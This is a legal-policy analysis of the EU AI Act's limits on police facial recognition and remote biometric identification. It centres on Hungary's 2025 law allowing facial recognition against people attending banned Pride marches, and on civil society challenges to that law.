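The closest prohibition covers predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality. The European Commission gives a similar case as an example of what falls outside it, in which an AI system flags reasonably suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd, with a meaningful human assessment before anyone acts. The paper was therefore right that such cameras would remain legal but wrong about the reason. A ban on behavioural detection might have stopped them, but the Parliament had narrowly rejected it in June 2023.

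### Secrecy and national security

Police and migration authorities do not have to publish a summary of their impact assessments, as other public authorities must. Day and colleagues explain that information about the high-risk systems these authorities use goes into a non-public database, so people may never learn that the police use such a system. The Commission's annual reports make the use of live RBI slightly more transparent. They could show how many requests the courts approved across a country, but a protester could not use them to find out whether the cameras were on at a particular march.

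Someone who does find out can complain to the authorities. According to the paper, though, civil society organisations can represent people only where consumer rights are involved. They could complain for a group harmed by credit scoring, but not for protesters whom the police had scanned in the street. One protester is much less likely than an organisation to have the time and evidence to complain.

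The national security exemption in Article 2(3) goes further, because none of the Act's duties apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whether by a public authority or a private company. Day and colleagues warn that governments could invoke it to introduce mass biometric surveillance that the Act would otherwise prohibit. They add that France and Hungary have already used national security to justify restrictions on assembly, association and expression.

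The word "exclusively" sets a limit that the paper hardly discusses. If an intelligence service shares its face recognition with detectives who investigate burglaries, the detectives' use is law enforcement, and the Act applies to it. But someone has to discover that the detectives have access, and the authorities that enforce the Act do not supervise systems outside it. Day and colleagues wanted case-by-case assessment instead, so that a government would have to justify each exception under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a court would have a justification to examine. They write that the exemption arrived in the last stages of the trilogue, but the Council had included it in its own text a year earlier, and only the Parliament's consent came late.

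### Did the Act legalise facial recognition or restrict it?

After the December deal, EDRi said the EU had taken its first steps towards legalising live facial recognition in public. Amnesty called the lack of a full ban a missed opportunity and warned of a damaging global precedent. In their paper, Iwańska and her co-authors make a similar point about the AI Act's national security exemption. They argue that it swayed the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, towards a similar exemption in its AI convention.

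Defenders of the deal replied that the Act restricts something that had been unregulated, which is only partly true. The EU had no specific rules on live facial recognition by the police, and the list of purposes, the registration and the 24-hour deadline are new. But data protection law already applied, and Recital 39 of the Act refers to its existing requirements for police use of biometric data.

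Whether the Act restricts or legalises live facial recognition therefore depends on whether a country's police were already using it. Where they were scanning crowds under vague general powers, the government must now write a proper law and involve a court. Elsewhere, the Act gives governments a model for introducing the technology.

Day and colleagues did consider it important that the Act recognises some uses of AI as unacceptable, and they accepted that it holds developers to high technical standards, for example on documentation and data quality. They also wrote that they had "successfully convinced EU institutions" of the need for fundamental rights impact assessments. They hoped the Commission's AI Office could fix some of the weaknesses through the template it had to write for these assessments, and they planned to contribute to that work.

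## Hungary's facial recognition law and the enforcement of the ban

### The plan of August 2024

In August 2024, as the AI Act entered into force, Iwańska and colleagues set out what civil society could still do about its biometric rules. They called Article 5 "a major win for civil society advocacy" but feared that its exceptions could undermine it. The paper Iwańska had co-written in April described a blanket police exception for biometric categorisation. The August report more carefully describes the exception as covering only the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets. However, it repeats the mistaken claim that the police may delay the impact assessment in an emergency.

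The most urgent task was to influence the Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions. Iwańska and colleagues wanted groups to send examples of existing systems that the guidelines should treat as banned, with legal reasoning and proposed wording. EDRi's coalition had already submitted evidence in June. The February 2025 guidelines interpreted some provisions strictly, including the definition of real-time use, but it is hard to tell how much the coalition's evidence contributed.

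A bolder idea was to ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the exceptions to the RBI ban for breaching the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A national government or an EU institution would have had to bring the case within two months of the Act's publication. Iwańska and colleagues suggested that this could be Austria, where the digital rights group epicenter.works could approach the government, or the European Data Protection Supervisor, who had argued for a full ban. They thought a government was unlikely to agree. The deadline passed that autumn, apparently without a case, and the exceptions remain in force.

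Countries can also adopt stricter rules than the Act, including a full ban on live and post RBI. The authors saw some hope of this in Germany and Austria but expected most governments to authorise live RBI, as Ireland and Sweden had begun to do. Italy authorised it in August 2026, in a decree implementing the AI Act. Vinciguerra (2026) reports in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie* that the government approved the decree after a warning from Brussels and a week of argument between two governing parties. The final text kept the facial recognition scheme but required checks by a prosecutor and a judge, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and strengthened the role of the data protection authority. McConvey reported that Italy had switched on live facial recognition by October. The pressure seems to have produced better safeguards, but not a ban. Iwańska and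 colleagues had warned in 2024 that the authorities Italy had chosen to enforce the Act were not independent of the government, which makes the judges' checks more important.

The report also recommended preparing a strong first test case for 2025. It identified a gap in enforcement, because the prohibitions would apply from February 2025 but countries had until later that year to set up the authorities that receive complaints. (The report gives June as the deadline, but the Act sets it at 2 August.) Even then, an authority must take a complaint into account but need not issue a decision on it. The report also called for Reclaim Your Face to mobilise people against national laws that authorise RBI.

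Hungary became the test case in the spring of 2025, during that gap. ECNL worked on it with EDRi, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union. ECNL's 2026 account, *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, describes a legal analysis, an open letter and support for Hungarian groups, but does not mention Reclaim Your Face.

### What Hungary changed

On 18 March 2025, the Hungarian parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public consultation. Spike (2025) reported in *Hungary passes anti-LGBTQ+ law banning Pride events* that opponents set off rainbow-coloured smoke bombs in the chamber. The amendments took effect on 15 April.

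The change to the Assembly Act required the police to ban any assembly that breached a provision of Hungary's child protection law. The 2021 provision prohibited giving minors access to content that promotes or displays homosexuality or gender reassignment. In practice, this banned Pride marches. The second amendment made taking part in a banned assembly an infraction, a minor offence. The government said it was protecting children's physical, mental and moral development, and its EU affairs minister, János Bóka, denied that there was any "Pride ban", according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

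The third amendment concerned facial recognition, which the police could previously use for an infraction only if the offence carried a custodial sentence. ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) explains that the amendment let them use it for every infraction, from attending a banned march to jaywalking.

Eva Simon of Liberties, Karolina Iwańska, Ella Jakubowska of EDRi and Adam Remport of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union reconstructed the matching process in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2025). As they understand it, the process works as follows:

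1. The police take a still image of a face. At a demonstration, it would come from their own video footage.
2. They send it through a direct connection to a system run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences.
3. The system converts the face into a biometric template and compares it with a register of templates made from identity cards, passports, driving licences and, where they exist, criminal and asylum records.
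4. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which of them may be the suspect.

A station camera with a watchlist scans everyone to find a few wanted people. In Hungary, an officer instead picks a face from the crowd and searches for it in a register that presumably includes nearly every adult citizen, so marchers cannot count on being missing from it. Each search returns five matches, which can include people who were never at the march. Unless the register holds several templates of the same person, at least four of the five are wrong, so searches for 1,000 marchers would produce at least 4,000 wrong matches for the police to rule out.

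### The argument that the law breaks the AI Act

The legal analysis lists Iwańska and three co-authors, so its views can be attributed to her jointly with them. ECNL's summary of 28 April 2025 names only the four organisations.

To show that the Hungarian law permits something Article 5(1)(h) prohibits, Simon and colleagues have to establish that the system performs remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, that the police can use it in real time, that they use it for law enforcement, and that no exception applies.

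They assume the first point without arguing for it. This is reasonable for faces taken from crowd footage, because the marchers take no active part in being identified. The point would be less clear if an officer stopped a marcher and openly photographed her from a metre away.

Hungary could argue that policing infractions is not law enforcement because infractions are not crimes. The authors reply that Hungary's data protection law places infraction proceedings under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the handling of data in criminal matters. They also cite the Court of Justice's ruling in C-439/19, under which whether an offence is criminal depends on its nature and penalty as well as its classification in national law. This is convincing, because a government could otherwise escape the ban by calling an offence an infraction.

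It is even clearer that no exception applies, because identifying people for joining a march serves none of the three permitted purposes. The Hungarian law also lacks the safeguards that the Act requires even for a permitted purpose. The AI policy specialist Laura Caroli argued in heise's *Pride parades* that Hungary could not justify the law by invoking national security or presenting Pride as a terrorist threat. She is probably right about national security, because fining people for jaywalking is ordinary police work.

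### Minutes or days

Whether the Hungarian system is "real-time" is much less certain. The Act does not specify how long a delay can be before a search stops being real-time. According to Simon and colleagues, a use is real-time under the Commission's guidelines unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left the scene.

The authors conclude that the Hungarian system meets this test because the police have a direct connection to it and can start infraction proceedings on the spot. They acknowledge that they inferred both the direct connection and the use of police video from Hungarian legislation. They had filed a freedom of information request with the police to confirm these assumptions but doubted they would get a satisfactory answer. They also asked the Commission's AI Office to find out from the Hungarian authorities how the connection works and how long it takes to obtain.

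Suppose that a police camera films a woman at a banned march. The legal result depends on when the police run the search:

| | Search within minutes | Search two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Where she is | Probably still at the march | Gone |
| Type of use | Real-time RBI | Post RBI |
| Article 5 | Prohibits the search | Does not prohibit it |
| Court approval under the AI Act | Could not make the search lawful | Probably not needed to identify her for the first time |
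| Start of the relevant rules | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The image, the register, the five matches and the fine are the same in both cases. This supports EDRi's argument that the delay makes little difference to people's rights, although a live match lets officers stop her before she leaves.

The argument about infractions even helps the police in the second case. If taking part in a banned march counts as a criminal offence, a picture of someone marching is the kind of objective fact that, under Article 26(10), lets the police make a first identification without approval. They would still have to show that the search was strictly necessary, but they could avoid the Article 5 ban just by waiting to run it.

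Other cases fall in between. If the police run the search after 40 minutes, the woman may be two kilometres from the camera but still in the march, and it is unclear whether she has left "the scene". ECNL's summary suggests a wider test, under which a delayed system is real-time if identification is fast enough to affect people's behaviour during the event. This test is too wide, because the prospect of a fine arriving by mail a week later may also keep people away, so much post RBI would count as real-time RBI.

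ECNL argues more convincingly from the system's design, pointing out that the police can feed newly recorded material straight into it, whereas in post RBI the material exists independently of the search. This shows that the system can work in real time. But Article 5 prohibits the use of real-time RBI, and the ability to search within minutes does not prove that the police do so. The complaint is therefore strongest against the legislation, which gives the police access for every infraction and apparently does nothing to stop them from searching while a march is still going on. Proving that the police broke the ban would require the times at which they recorded and searched particular images.

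The second half of the analysis relies on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which the timing of identification matters much less. EU data protection authorities regard any police processing of biometric data as a serious interference with rights, and the Law Enforcement Directive allows it only where strictly necessary. The analysis cites *Glukhin v. Russia*, which also concerned a minor offence, and European Court of Human Rights rulings against Poland and Russia for refusing to allow marches for minority rights. If Hungary could not lawfully ban Pride, it had no legitimate reason to identify the people who went, whether within minutes or two days later.

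### The response in Brussels and at Pride

The Commission said it would examine the law. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that its conclusion would depend on whether the police used facial recognition live or only afterwards, according to heise. That is legally correct, but it made the decision depend on facts that only the Hungarian authorities could supply. ECNL then coordinated an open letter from more than 40 organisations urging the Commission to investigate.

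The AI Office was an awkward body to ask. Iwańska and colleagues had explained in 2024 that national authorities supervise the AI systems used in their own countries, while the AI Office's enforcement powers concern general-purpose AI. So a Hungarian authority would have had to act against the Hungarian police. The Commission's real power was to bring infringement proceedings, through which it can take a government to the Court of Justice. ECNL also helped its Hungarian partners prepare submissions to the country's data protection authority and explore litigation.

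ECNL reports that people spotted facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs. These sightings are better evidence of live use than the wording of the law, but they do not show that the police matched anyone's face, and ECNL does not mention anyone fined after a match. ECNL's 2025 headline said that the law "violates" the AI Act, but by 2026 it was writing, more cautiously, that the law "likely violates" it.

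The marches also test the claim that surveillance keeps people at home. ECNL estimates that a record 200,000 to 300,000 people attended Budapest Pride in 2025. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* called it the country's biggest anti-government demonstration in years. Some people may well have stayed away for fear of the cameras, but the ban evidently brought out many more. The police are also less likely to fine any one person in a huge crowd than in a smaller march. After the Budapest march, the government threatened to prosecute people who took part in the Pécs march.

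ECNL wrote in 2026 that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged". *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a chronology of rule-of-law developments from January to mid-August, lists no infringement case or court ruling on it. The Article 5 argument therefore still seems untested in court.

### The ruling on the 2021 law and the change of government

The argument from fundamental rights was more successful. On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 restrictions on showing homosexuality and transgender identities to minors were contrary to EU law. Wahl notes that the Court found breaches of the Charter and, for the first time, of the EU's founding values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union. The Commission had brought the case over the 2021 law, so the Court did not decide whether facial recognition was lawful, but the Pride ban depended on the same restrictions.

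As a result, on 4 June prosecutors dropped the charges they had filed in February 2026 against the organisers of the Budapest and Pécs marches. HVG's *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergely ellen a Pride megszervezése miatt* (2026) reported that prosecutors no longer considered the actions of Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, a crime because the police had banned the march under a provision that breached EU law.

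Viktor Orbán's party lost the 12 April election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats. The new interior minister, Gábor Pósfai, said that Pride "must be made possible", but Brussels Signal's *Hungary new governement backs Budapest pride* (2026) reported that the government did not plan to repeal the restrictions immediately. The police accepted the march announced for 27 June 2026, although the law was still in force.

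Nine days before that march, six organisations, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, asked the government and parliamentary committees to repeal the 2025 amendments. According to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől* (2026), they wanted parliament to restore the earlier version of the facial recognition law and then consult the public on how serious an offence must be to justify using the technology. They were asking for less than a ban, since the earlier law already allowed facial recognition for infractions that carried a custodial sentence.

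In October 2026, parliament removed the LGBTQ restrictions from the child protection law. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reported that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but called for a review of other discriminatory provisions. The vote probably leaves the Pride ban with few provisions to refer to. But Meduza mentions no change to the facial recognition law, and the police power to run facial recognition searches for any infraction does not depend on the Pride ban. Without a separate repeal, the police could still use it against jaywalkers or people at other banned demonstrations. ECNL said it would support its Hungarian partners in seeking repeal and would back possible litigation if the law stayed in place.

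### The later start for post RBI

In April 2025, ECNL expected the rules on post RBI to take effect in 2026. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed them and the other duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, police in any EU country can search recorded footage without following Article 26(10), although data protection law and the Charter still apply.

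Article 111 may give older systems longer to comply. The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before their start date only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by August 2030. If Hungary's system falls under this rule, the police could keep searching footage of demonstrations for several more years before they have to meet the AI Act's conditions for post RBI.
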